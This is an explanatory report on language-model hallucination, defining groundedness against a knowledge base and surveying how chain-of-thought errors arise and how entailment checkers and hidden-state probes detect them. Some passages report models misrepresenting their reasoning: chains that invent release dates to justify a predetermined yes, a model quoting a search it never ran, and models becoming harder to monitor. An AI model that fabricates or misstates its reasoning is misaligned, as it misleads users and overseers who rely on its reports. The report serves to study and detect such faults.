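# Hallucination as Ungrounded Generation, and Whether Formal Groundedness Checks Can Catch It

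## What it means for a statement to be grounded

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting a likely next word from the words before it. The text is usually fluent, but some of it has no support, such as a description of a shop that does not exist or a date that appears in no document. Researchers call this hallucination. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) defines it as fluent text that is "factually inaccurate or unsupported by external evidence". These are two different faults, because a document can support an inaccurate statement, and an accurate statement can lack support. *FaithBench* (2024), a benchmark of machine-written summaries, illustrates the difference. If a passage states that water has a smell, a summary stating that water is odorless is true but still a hallucination, in the sense that it departs from the passage.

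A claim is grounded when it follows from a knowledge base. The knowledge base is a specified, finite set of accepted statements, documents or records, such as a staff handbook, a patient's file or the web pages that a search returned. A hallucination here is an asserted claim that is not grounded, whether or not it is true. A groundedness check tests whether each claim follows from the knowledge base.

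Fluent text can fail such a check because predicting the next word doesn't involve comparing it with a knowledge base. Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025) point out in *VeriCoT* that language models have no explicit mechanism for verifying the logic of what they write. If most employers have a rule, a model is likely to write that this employer has it, whether or not it does. Training also leads models to guess for statistical reasons.

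### An example: Ana's study leave

Suppose an employer's knowledge base contains two statements:

- Ana started on 1 March 2024.
- Anyone with 12 months' service may take 10 days' study leave.

Someone asks a model whether Ana may take study leave in June 2026. The model reasons in four steps:

1. Ana started in March 2024.
2. She has 27 months' service.
3. Her manager must approve.
4. So she may take 10 days.

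Reasoning of this kind is called a chain of thought when a model writes it out before or along with its answer, and each statement in it is a step. Writing out the steps helps models with problems that need several inferences, and it lets readers inspect the reasoning as well as the answer. The answer alone can mislead because it can be correct even when a step is wrong. Feng and colleagues describe a chain about Charlie, born in 2005, which correctly concludes that Charlie qualifies for a benefit in 2023. That conclusion would still be correct if a faulty step put Charlie's age at "at most 15", when the birth year supports only "at most 18".

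Ana's chain also has a sound conclusion but a bad step, the requirement that a manager approve. That requirement is plausible, and many workplaces have one, but it appears nowhere in the knowledge base.

### Entailed, contradicted, or neither

Logic supplies exact terms for this. A premise is an accepted statement from which a step is derived. Premises entail a claim when the claim must be true if they are all true; it is not enough that they make the claim likely. Write *K* for the knowledge base and *c* for a claim. There are then three cases, which Feng and colleagues use to sort the steps of a chain:

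- *K* entails *c*, written *K* ⊨ *c*.
- *K* contradicts *c*, written *K* ⊨ ¬*c*: if everything in *K* is true, *c* must be false.
- *K* does neither. The claim is compatible with everything in *K* and does not follow from it.

The cases exclude one another as long as *K* is consistent. (An inconsistent set of statements entails every claim along with its negation.)

That Ana started in March 2024 follows directly from her start date. That she has 27 months' service also follows, but only if the check includes calendar arithmetic and the assumption that her service has been continuous since that date. This assumption is unstated, and almost every everyday inference depends on a similar one. That she may take 10 days follows from the leave rule and her length of service.

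The claim about the manager's approval falls under "neither" because the two statements neither entail it nor rule it out. If the chain had put Ana's service at 8 months, the knowledge base would have contradicted it. Both claims would be ungrounded, but they need different repairs. If the record is right, the figure of 8 months is wrong and should be corrected. The claim about approval might be true, and one more statement in the knowledge base could settle it. "Study leave needs a manager's approval" would entail it, and "study leave needs nobody's approval" would contradict it.

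The final answer follows from the other premises without the approval step. The step can still do harm, because Ana may wait for a signature that nobody requires.

### True claims without support, and false claims with it

Whether a claim is grounded depends only on the knowledge base, while its truth depends on the world. Two sentences from Ana's case illustrate all four combinations of true or false and grounded or ungrounded.

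| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Grounded** | "Ana has 27 months' service", when the record of her start date is right | "Ana has 27 months' service", when a clerk typed the wrong year and she really started in March 2026 |
| **Not grounded** | "Her manager must approve", when the employer has this rule and nobody entered it in the knowledge base | "Her manager must approve", when the employer has no such rule |

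A check that uses only the knowledge base must return the same verdict across each row. Karpowicz (2025) proves the general form of this point in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*. The paper defines a set *E* of authorized evidence and its closure *E*\*, which contains everything that permitted reasoning can derive from *E*. An answer is grounded when all of its content lies inside *E*\*. This definition does not refer to the truth, so the answer and the closure together determine the verdict. A program can compute that verdict if the answer makes finitely many claims and there is a procedure for deciding whether any given claim belongs to *E*\*.

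Two examples show that groundedness is independent of truth. In the first, a model has documents about Australia's population and largest cities, none of which identifies the capital, and it answers that the capital is Canberra. The answer is true but ungrounded, because the documents don't support it. In the second, a model has a document that wrongly states that water boils at 100°C at every altitude, and it repeats that figure for the summit of Everest. This answer is grounded but false, because water boils there at about 70°C.

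*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) uses a broader definition of grounded falsehood, counting a response as "grounded but incorrect" if the source is wrong or if the model misinterprets it. Under the definition used here, a misreading is ungrounded because the claim does not follow from the source. The stricter definition is worth keeping because it separates errors in the knowledge base, which no check against that knowledge base can find, from errors in the model's reading, which a good check should find.

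Karpowicz's proof shows that both mismatches are possible, but not how common they are. *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026) reports an experiment that isolates lucky guesses, which are correct but unsupported answers. Each prompt lacks a value that the answer needs, and the experimenters complete it with two hidden worlds that the model cannot tell apart. The missing value makes the model's answer right in one world and wrong in the other. Across 64 such cases, 54 answers were correct but only 43 were supported, so 11 were correct by luck. A controller then looked for unsupported claims using only the visible information, and fetched the missing evidence in 21 cases. This corrected all ten wrong answers and provided support for the eleven lucky ones, which did not change.

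The near-even split between lucky guesses and errors comes from how the worlds were paired, so it doesn't show how often guesses succeed in ordinary use. A rule about support found every error without access to any correct answers, but about half of its requests for evidence concerned answers that were already right.

*Composition, Not Conversation* (2026) gives less artificial figures for models that answer questions about images. The experimenters delivered the evidence in layers and counted the correct answers that a model gave before the relevant layer arrived. Accuracy fell from 40.1% to 28.7% when those answers no longer counted as correct, so nearly three in ten correct answers preceded their evidence. Stronger models did this less often, but they still did it. Gemini-3.7-Flash was right 83.0% of the time and right with grounding 58.8% of the time. Timing is an imperfect proxy for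 grounding, since a model might guess early and then confirm the guess when the evidence arrives, but that probably doesn't explain all of the 24-point gap.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination

According to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025), the term "hallucination" entered this field through machine translation, where it referred to translations unrelated to the source text. Research on summarization then introduced a distinction that is still standard between intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, and extrinsic hallucinations, which add something the source neither supports nor contradicts. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) illustrates both with a news article reporting that the US regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary that gives the year as 2021 contains an intrinsic hallucination. A summary that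 adds that China has started clinical trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, which the article never mentions, contains an extrinsic hallucination, even though the added claim may well be true.

In logical terms, then, intrinsic hallucination is contradiction and extrinsic hallucination is the case of neither. Ana's manager is an extrinsic hallucination.

The match is looser in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, the 2020 paper that set out the division for summaries. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues sorted errors by where the material came from. They called an error intrinsic if the summary recombined words from the article into an unsupported claim, even if nothing in the article contradicted it. One example calls Zac Goldsmith a "former London mayoral candidate". They classed this as intrinsic because the article is about Goldsmith and the London mayoral race, although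 they objected only that the article does not confirm the description. Under the later definition, it would arguably be extrinsic. Comparing counts of the two types across papers therefore requires some care.

Maynez and colleagues also measured how often additions are true. They took 500 BBC articles, each with one summary by a journalist and four by machines, and had three annotators mark every span that the article did not support. Between 73% and 79% of the machine summaries contained a hallucination, as did 76.9% of the journalists' summaries. The journalists used background knowledge to write introductions to their stories, and the researchers presumed that what they added was true. The researchers checked the machines' additions and found that over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were erroneous. The models were small by present standards, and this rate will not carry over to current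 ones. The comparison with the journalists does carry over, because both groups added unsupported material about equally often but differed greatly in how often it was true.

Researchers have disagreed ever since about whether a true addition counts as a fault. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) calls such additions factual hallucinations: names and other entities that a reader cannot infer from the document but that are correct according to world knowledge. Maynez and colleagues were willing to accept them where they improved the summary. The practical objection is that someone who has only the source cannot tell a true addition from a false one, and in work such as deciding who gets leave, a claim that nobody can trace is of little use even when it is right.

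*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) goes further and redefines an extrinsic hallucination as output inconsistent with the model's training data. Suppose a model whose training data ended in September 2023 names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. By late 2024 that was false, because Paris had hosted the Games, but *HalluLens* does not count it as a hallucination because it agrees with the training data. Conversely, if a model is given a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars and is asked what it says, the answer "Paris" is factually correct but still a hallucination, because it contradicts the document.

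Their definition suits the study of how models learn, but it is awkward for checking because, as they acknowledge, the relevant passage could be anywhere in the training data. Their own tests use Wikipedia as a stand-in for that data and include questions about things that do not exist. A groundedness check needs a reference it can read, so training data does not count as a knowledge base in this report. If a model with no documents answers "Tokyo", the answer is ungrounded until somebody supplies a record that entails it.

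### Why factuality and groundedness scores disagree

A factuality score measures answers against the facts as an outside authority records them, while a groundedness score measures them against the text the model received or cited. A model can do well on one and badly on the other, as *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) found by running 15 models through both kinds of test. Its grounding test asks for long answers based on a supplied document, and its "parametric" test asks short factual questions that the model must answer from memory.

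| Model | Grounding | Parametric |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 63.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 | 30.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 76.4 |
| o3 | 36.2 | 57.1 |

Only the rankings, not the scores, can be compared across columns, because the researchers deliberately kept memory questions that were hard for other models. OpenAI's o3 came fourth of the 15 on memory and second from last on grounding, while Gemini 2.5 Flash came ninth on memory and second on grounding. Gemini 3 Pro scored much higher on memory than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and slightly lower on grounding. All of these models are at least a year old, but there is no obvious reason why remembering facts and keeping to a document should have become the same skill since.

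Those two tests use different questions, but in *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) scored the same answers both ways. They sent 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026 and collected the AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above the search results. A trained classifier judged whether the cited pages supported each cited statement. After correction for the classifier's errors, an estimated 56.7% of these statements were supported, with a wide interval of 45% to 69%. One overview told a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, which none of the cited pages advised. A second model graded the overviews against criteria written by physicians, and they earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy. The two scores were unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.01, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Overviews without citations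 did about as well on the physicians' criteria as those with them.

Grounding may still be related to truth. Of the accuracy points that the overviews lost, 89% were for missing content and only 11% for stated errors. A groundedness check examines only the claims an answer makes, so it could not detect much of what the physicians' criteria penalized.

*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) compared the factuality of individual claims made by chat assistants that search the web. In ChatGPT's answers, claims supported by the answer's own citations had an average factuality score of 3.47, claims supported only by search results the answer didn't cite averaged 3.33, and claims that no retrieved page supported averaged 2.84. Support from a retrieved page is therefore some evidence that a claim is true, though it is no more reliable than the page itself.

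## What counts as a hallucinated fact in a chain of thought

The steps in a chain of thought serve different purposes. "Ana started on 1 March 2024" repeats a record, "She has 27 months' service" gives the result of a calculation, and "Let me look at the dates again" makes no claim about Ana. A single test would misjudge at least one of them.

It helps to sort steps by what would ground them. According to *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the hallucination detector HDM2 similarly sorts the sentences of a finished answer into four classes: claims about the supplied context, common knowledge, facts specific to an enterprise, and innocuous sentences. A chain of thought also contains inferences and suppositions, which need classes of their own.

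### Six kinds of step

| Kind of step | Example | It is a hallucination when |
|---|---|---|
| Fact from the prompt | "Ana started on 1 March 2024" | the accepted part of the prompt does not entail it |
| Fact recalled from training | "The British tax year begins on 6 April" | nothing in the knowledge base entails it, even if it is true |
| Common-sense premise | "Service begins on a person's first day" | it goes beyond the general knowledge that the check accepts |
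| Inference or calculation | "She has 27 months' service" | it does not follow from grounded premises |
| Supposition | "Suppose she took six months off" | the chain later treats it as established |
| Remark | "Let me look at the dates again" | never, unless it also reports something |

A prompt is not automatically part of the knowledge base. An employer's handbook usually is, while something the user says in passing may not be. Lu and colleagues' study includes the question of why network nodes must validate UDP checksums, which detect transmission errors, to stop attackers forging a security code. The relevant internet standard contains no such rule. If that standard is the knowledge base, "Nodes must do this" is a hallucination, although "The user says that nodes must do this" is grounded in the prompt.

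Training data does not count as a knowledge base. If Ana's employer supplies only its leave rules, a step about the tax year that the model recalls from training is ungrounded. The remedy is to choose a knowledge base that suits the questions, for example by adding a tax guide. Common-sense premises also come from training, but people rarely write them down, so the designer of a check must specify which ones it accepts.

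The step "Suppose six months of unpaid leave do not count; then she has 21 months' service" asserts only a conditional. Logic gives an exact test for it, because *K* together with the supposition *s* entails the conclusion *c* exactly when *K* entails "if *s*, then *c*". The fault arises when a later step drops the "if" and states that Ana has 21 months' service. In one of the chains that Lu and colleagues examined, the model generated text doubting a false claim in the question, then introduced "if" assumptions that made the claim look reasonable, and ended with a false answer. Similarly, a hedged step such as "Perhaps her manager must approve" becomes a hallucination when a later step drops the "perhaps".

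A remark that looks like thinking aloud can also need grounding if it reports an event. Lu and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to write long chains of thought, which document RFC 3866 had made obsolete. (RFCs are the numbered documents that define internet standards.) RFC 3866 concerns language tags in a directory protocol, but the model described it as a document about email headers. After some hesitation, it wrote that a search would bring up the RFC Editor's page, and it quoted the supposed page, including an author's name and the wrong title. From this it concluded that RFC 3866 made nothing obsolete, which is false. A remark like "I checked, and it says this" needs grounding, which a log of the model's searches could provide, while "Let me check" needs none.

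### Inherited, retracted and unsourced steps

Suppose a chain wrongly states that Ana has 8 months' service in June 2026 and continues, "So she will reach 12 months in October." The arithmetic in the second step is correct, but it relies on a false figure. Let *P* be the premises that a step *c* relies on. The step is locally valid when *P* ⊨ *c*, and it is grounded when *K* ⊨ *c*. A locally valid step is also grounded if *K* entails everything in *P*, but it may be ungrounded if *K* does not.

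The step about October is therefore an inherited hallucination, and a check should count it separately from the step that introduced the error. Otherwise one early error in a long chain can be counted twenty times. A check must also test local validity against *P* alone. The claim of 8 months contradicts the record of Ana's start date, so a check that pooled the knowledge base with all earlier steps would have an inconsistent set of premises and would accept every later step.

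*Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a second study with the same first author, makes this distinction in more than 10,000 chains. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled each step for whether the step itself introduced incorrect or unsupported information and for whether the chain up to that point was contaminated. In the chains by Llama-3.1-8B, 38.8% of steps introduced an error, but the chain was contaminated at 59.0% of steps. At least a fifth of all steps therefore introduced no error themselves but came in a chain that was already contaminated.

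The two labels also deal with retraction. If a model writes "8 months", rereads the start date and continues with 27, the first figure was still a hallucination when the model asserted it, and someone who stopped reading there would have been misled. But once the model withdraws the figure, it is no longer a premise and does not count against an answer that never uses it. Lu and colleagues likewise allow a contaminated chain to become clean again, but only at a step that is itself correct. *Where Does Reasoning Break?* (Alvarez and Baheri, 2026) uses a stricter convention that counts every step after the first error as incorrect. This is convenient for locating the first error, but it would mark all of the corrected reasoning about Ana as incorrect.

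The two-label scheme requires a chain to count as clean at its last step if the final answer is correct, and as contaminated if it is wrong. This rule does not fit groundedness, because it counts a chain that ends in a lucky guess as clean even though the guess is ungrounded.

A true step is also ungrounded if nobody can find a source for it, but a check should report such a step as "unsupported" because it has found no evidence that the step is false.

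The remaining hard case is a wrong inference from sourced facts. Suppose the knowledge base contains a record that Ana's colleague Ben has 8 months' service and a rule that people with 12 months' service may take study leave, and that the chain of thought includes the conclusion that Ben may not take it. This doesn't follow, because the rule doesn't cover people with less service. The inference is the hallucination, and looking up the individual facts would not reveal it.

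*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) separates these faults with a grid based on whether all the premises are true and whether the conclusion follows from them.

| | Conclusion follows | Conclusion does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| **All premises true** | Sound reasoning | Non-entailment |
| **At least one premise false** | Confabulation | "Hallucination" |

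They use the word "hallucination" only for chains that fail on both counts. If we replace "true" with "grounded" in the grid, every cell except the first contains a hallucination in this report's sense. The row and column show whether the fault lies in a premise, an inference or both.

### Errors about facts the model knows

*Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model states a false fact because it lacks the true one, using 2,500 mathematical problems and Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, judged the answers. For each wrong answer, it found the first sentence that made the solution go wrong and classified the error. A sentence that contradicted the problem or an earlier step was a context conflict. Any other false mathematical statement was a factual error, and the judge rewrote it as a self-contained question.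 The researchers then asked the small model that question without the rest of the chain. If it still answered wrongly, they recorded a knowledge gap.

Usually it answered correctly. The researchers repeated the classification with a second judge, GPT-OSS-120B, and obtained similar proportions.

| Outcome, as a share of all problems | Judged by Qwen3-235B | Judged by GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 66.3% | 64.4% |
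| Error about a fact the model gets right when asked alone | 22.8% | 21.0% |
| Context conflict | 7.1% | 10.2% |
| Knowledge gap | 3.8% | 4.4% |

Errors about known facts thus account for 68% of the wrong answers according to the first judge and 59% according to the second. In one example, a related model correctly listed the eleven proper divisors of 220 but added them up to 304 instead of 284.

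As that example suggests, the "facts" in this study are statements about arithmetic, algebra and how theorems apply. Many of them would count as calculations in the table of six kinds. The proportions may be quite different for dates, names or company rules, which a model either recalls or doesn't. The researchers also classified errors only in chains with wrong answers, so the figures leave out mistakes that a model later corrected or that didn't affect the answer.

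Hu and colleagues attribute the errors to interference from the surrounding reasoning. The re-asking test does not establish this by itself, because a model that slips at random on one sum in twenty would usually get the sum right the second time, with or without the context. Their other experiment is better evidence. When they added irrelevant conditions to problems without changing the answers, the model's accuracy fell from 89.7% to 75.1% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 78.0% to 71.2% on the harder MATH-500. The accuracy of a version trained to reason at greater length fell almost as much, by 13.3 and 6.0 points. Extra context therefore causes errors, but the experiment does not show what share of the original 22.8% it explains.

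This affects how a check should work. A test of whether the model knows a fact would pass most of these errors, because the model does know it. The check has to examine the statement that the model actually wrote. Most of these mistakes are within reach of such a check, since a calculator or a list of theorems is enough to expose them. (Training that rewards consistent steps also lowered the share of such errors, from 22.8% to 16.9%.)

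### How an error spreads

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which models trained to reason at length hallucinated more than ordinary models did. The survey covers work only up to June 2025, and current models may behave differently. These findings raise the question of why extra reasoning doesn't remove errors, even though models often reread and question their own steps, which researchers call reflection.

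The 2025 audit by Lu and colleagues examined what happens during reflection and counted a claim as hallucinated if it was factually wrong. The researchers wrote 1,515 questions, using RFCs as the knowledge base, and collected five answers to each from DeepSeek-R1. The model consistently gave wrong answers to 439 questions that contained no errors. Another 484 questions each contained three false statements, which the model mostly failed to correct. For comparison, the researchers used 500 questions that the model answered correctly. GPT-4o-mini, under human supervision, split the chains into claims and labelled them.

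| Average per chain | Correct answers | Wrong answers, accurate question | Wrong answers, false statements in question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 36.8 | 52.7 | 38.7 |
| False claims | 0.25 | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| Explicit reflections | 4.4 | 9.3 | 7.1 |
| Hedging words such as "perhaps" | 16.9 | 37.1 | 25.7 |
| Repetitions of each key claim | 1.3 | 1.4 | 2.1 |

On accurate questions, chains that went wrong contained about 2.1 times as many reflections and 2.2 times as many hedging words as correct chains. This is partly because the chains that went wrong were longer. Per claim, they contained about 1.5 times as many of each.

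In chains that ended badly, the model adopted more of its own false claims than of the false statements in the question. It rejected 45% of the question's false statements, corrected 29% and adopted 26%, or about 0.8 per chain. It also produced 5.3 false claims of its own per chain and adopted 2.9 of them. Lu and colleagues found that in some chains the model recognized an error in the question, then invented facts that made the question seem reasonable. Of the 863 candidate questions containing false statements, only 92 (10.7%) received five answers that corrected all three.

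Lu and colleagues conclude that reflection amplifies errors by raising the model's confidence in them. Their figures also fit a simpler explanation, that a model hesitates more and makes more mistakes when it doesn't know the answer. The groups differ in other ways too, since the accurate questions that the model got wrong asked for details such as publication dates, while those it got right asked for explanations. The researchers acknowledge that they inferred confidence from reading the chains rather than measuring it. The audit does show that reflection often fails to remove an error, and that a step that sounds like self-checking is not evidence that the model has checked anything.

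Researchers tested how hard it is to stop an error once it has appeared by editing 40 chains with false answers. They inserted a correction before, at or after the first false claim, cut the chain off there, and had a model write the rest. The model accepted 71.8% of the edits, but only 22.5% of them reversed the hallucinated outcome. Sometimes it accepted the correction and then made a different mistake. Earlier corrections affected the later reasoning more than late ones did. The model was a smaller one derived from DeepSeek-R1, so the original might have recovered more often. Still, replacing one bad step does not repair everything after it, so a check has to examine the new continuation as well.

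### Looking for errors inside the model

If early errors do the most damage, catching them as they occur would help. Some detectors try to do this without a knowledge base. As a model writes, it computes long lists of numbers called hidden states, and researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from these numbers whether a step is wrong.

Lu and colleagues trained probes of this kind on their labelled chains. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad step scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is chance. Across three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the AUC for single steps ranged from 0.87 to 0.93.

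However, the probe's performance changed along the chain. For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC fell from about 0.89 in the first third to about 0.82 in the last. With a fixed alarm threshold, the probe found only 31% to 34% of the errors in the first third but over 80% of those in the last. About three in four alarms were correct throughout. Early errors rank fairly well against other steps, but errors are rare at that stage and the evidence for each is weak, so few scores reach the threshold. Later scores are generally higher, but a new error is harder to tell from a normal step in a chain that has already gone wrong. A lower threshold for early steps would catch more of the errors that carry into later steps, but also raise more false alarms.

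The researchers also trained a probe to track whether the chain as a whole was contaminated. In the examples they plot, its score rises quickly after an error and falls only after several correct steps. They take this as a property of the model's reasoning, but it may come partly from the training method, which penalizes the probe when its contamination score is below the score for the current step and has no matching penalty when it is above.

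Alvarez and Baheri tried to detect the first error by looking for a sudden departure from the path that hidden states follow during correct reasoning. In their analysis, 83.9% of first errors fell outside the normal range of correct steps, compared with 41.1% of later steps. A model's hidden states can therefore look normal again while it builds on a mistake. The difference is probably overstated, because they used the correct labels to choose the directions for comparing states and gave first errors more weight than later ones.

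Without those labels, the task is much harder. On ProcessBench, a benchmark of mathematical solutions, their usable detector located the first error in 34.4% of cases, compared with 46.3% for a simple measure of the model's uncertainty about the next word. The detector scored 78.6% to 96.8% on three other datasets. But when the researchers trained it on one model and applied it to another, its AUC fell from about 0.94 to between 0.33 and 0.59, which is no better than guessing.

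Hidden-state detectors also need access to the model's internals, which users of commercial systems don't have. Nor do they identify the missing premise. A probe might flag the step about Ana's manager, but somebody would still have to search the leave rules to learn whether the step contradicts them or merely lacks support. Probes could help decide which steps to check first.

### Whether the written steps produced the answer

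So far we have treated the written chain as the model's reasoning, but the two can differ. Researchers call a chain faithful when it reflects the process that determined the answer. This is different from a summary's faithfulness to its source. Faithfulness is hard to observe directly, but contradictory answers can reveal that a chain is unfaithful.

Suppose someone asks a model whether one film came out later than another and, in a separate conversation, whether the second came out later than the first. Exactly one answer should be yes. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) found in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* that models sometimes answer yes to both. When they do, they often give the same film different release dates in the two chains, so each answer looks justified when its chain is read alone. It seems more likely that the model leaned towards "yes"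 and supplied dates to match than that the dates led to the answer. If they had, reversing the question would have reversed the answer.

A check against a film database would catch the false date. It would pass the other chain if all the dates in that chain were correct, even though the same leaning may have produced both answers.

A chain of thought sometimes goes wrong without stating a false fact. Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It reasoned correctly from the hemispheres and answered no in 198 of 200 attempts. Asked the reverse question, it wrongly answered no in 126 of 200. In one of these chains, it placed both correctly but then argued that "south of" has no practical meaning for places so far apart. This is a wrong inference from true premises, and the model set aside the ordinary meaning of "south of"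 only when that meaning required a yes.

Arcuschin and colleagues tested 15 models on 4,834 pairs of such questions, with ten answers to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if accuracy on its two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the error matched a general bias towards yes or no on that type of question. The rate was 13.5% for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a low limit on reasoning length. With a much higher limit, Claude's rate rose slightly because on some questions it stopped declining to answer and invented reasons instead. These are old models, and the newer ones among them were not always more faithful than their predecessors.

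Alternatively, rewording a question may change which facts the model recalls, and the different facts may produce the contradictory answers. As evidence against this, the researchers could partly read a model's leaning from its hidden states before the chain began. Cox and colleagues found the same for final answers in five small models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. On most of their yes-or-no tasks, a probe applied just before the first word of reasoning predicted the final answer with an AUC above 0.9. They then altered the hidden states to push the models towards the opposite answer. On a question about Lionel Messi, one model wrote that he is a basketball player and reached the matching wrong conclusion.

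The chain sometimes helped determine the answer, though. On logic problems the AUC was only 0.69 to 0.88, and writing out the steps helped most on these problems. Gemma 2 9B solved 65.4% of them without a chain and 89.6% with one. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) also points out that reasoning can still be faithful when it comes after the conclusion. For example, a person who sees at once that 91 is not prime can afterwards give the true reason, that it is 7 times 13.

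Sometimes there may be little chain of thought to read. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

Checking the written steps therefore means checking an argument. If every step the answer depends on follows from the knowledge base, anyone who accepts the knowledge base has good reason to accept the answer, however the model arrived at it. This is enough for Ana, who wants to know whether the rules entitle her to leave. Her employer might also want to know whether the model treats all employees alike, which no check of Ana's chain can show. The employer would have to compare the model's answers across cases that should come out the same way, as Arcuschin and colleagues did.

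## Checking claims against a text with trained entailment models

To check a chain's written steps, we need to decide whether each one follows from the knowledge base. Most deployed systems use a second model for this, which reads a claim alongside a passage and predicts whether the passage supports the claim. These systems usually check finished answers, but the method works equally well on single steps.

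### From an answer to a score

Suppose the answer is "Ana may take 10 days' study leave, and her manager must approve it." A typical check has four stages:

1. A program splits the answer into claims: "Ana may take 10 days' study leave" and "Ana's manager must approve her study leave".
2. A search retrieves the passages in the knowledge base that look relevant to each claim.
3. A model labels each pair of passage and claim as entailed, contradicted or neither.
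4. A rule combines the labels into a score.

Researchers call the task in the third stage natural language inference (NLI). They train NLI models on many pairs labelled by people or larger models, and the trained model gives a probability for each label. Many checkers then merge "contradicted" and "neither" into "unsupported", so users can't tell whether a step needs correcting or only lacks a source.

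Let *s*(*d*, *c*) be the model's estimate of the probability that passage *d* supports claim *c*. With several passages, a common rule takes the highest value of *s* and accepts the claim if it exceeds a threshold such as 0.5. *Detecting Hallucinations for Large Language Model-based Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the popular RAGAS faithfulness measure, which scores a whole answer by the share of its statements that the source supports. The answer about Ana would score 0.5. A stricter rule accepts an answer only if every claim passes. This suits chains of thought better, because a 20-step chain with one invented premise would still score 0.95 on the RAGAS measure, even if the conclusion depended on that premise.

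Some systems check the whole response without splitting it. NVIDIA's *Hallucinations & Fact-Checking*, a guide to its software for controlling chatbots, includes an example prompt for having a language model judge, yes or no, whether the retrieved passages entail the response. The software turns the reply into a number between 0 and 1, and the chatbot refuses to answer if that number is below 0.5.

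### Splitting and searching

Splitting a claim into parts is meant to expose a single error in an otherwise accurate claim. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes how an NLI model may label a three-part claim as supported when the evidence strongly supports two parts but contradicts the third. The paper's remedy is to label the parts separately and reject the claim if the evidence refutes any of them.

However, splitting a sentence into separate claims can change its meaning. "Ana may take leave if she has 12 months' service" asserts neither "Ana may take leave" nor "Ana has 12 months' service". Pronouns are also a problem, because nobody can check "She may take leave" without knowing who "she" is. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) therefore prompts the model to rewrite each sentence so that it stands alone and to identify how its parts are related before splitting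 it.

Splitting a claim into separate facts before checking it has had mixed results. *MiniCheck* (2024) found that splitting barely changed GPT-4's performance and did not consistently help smaller checkers, although checking the usual two to four facts per claim took about two to four times as much computation. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) suggests that the results depend on the evidence supplied and the quality of the parts. Splitting raised accuracy by 4.9 points on one dataset when each part came with its own evidence, but lowered it by 5.2 points on another, where the parts were unreliable and all shared the original evidence. Splitting is therefore most useful when the system also searches for evidence separately for each part.

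The search can cause errors. If it misses the leave rule, Ana's entitlement looks unsupported. If it returns another employer's leave rule, her entitlement may look supported by a rule that doesn't apply to her. *Automated Call for Action* (2026) describes a system that screens for breaches of environmental law. It notes that RAGAS measures faithfulness against whatever the search retrieved, so a report that cites the wrong condition can still count as faithful.

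### Claims that need several passages

Ana's entitlement follows from her start date and the leave rule together. If these are in separate passages, neither passage alone entails the claim, so a check that uses only the highest passage score should reject it.

In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) tested how splitting a document affects a checker's verdicts by giving the same checker each document whole and then in pieces. When the cuts separated words that the claim shared with the document, the verdict changed from supported to unsupported in more than 10% of cases on 8 of 11 datasets. The opposite change occurred in fewer than 5% of cases.

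We can give the model all the passages at once, but it may then fill any gaps from memory. Cheng, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *INTEGROUND* with 1,625 claims that each need several pieces of evidence. They sometimes supplied all the evidence, in which case the checker should accept the claim, and sometimes left part of it out, in which case the checker should reject it. The table gives the share of correct verdicts for two of their four sources, EntailmentBank (elementary science) and MuSiQue (facts combined from several documents).

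| Checker | EntailmentBank, complete | EntailmentBank, incomplete | MuSiQue, complete | MuSiQue, incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLI model (xlarge) | 87.1% | 79.4% | 47.6% | 94.8% |
| GPT-4o | 97.4% | 34.4% | 48.0% | 84.2% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 99.7% | 16.8% | 47.6% | 86.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.3% | 67.9% | 31.4% | 98.4% |

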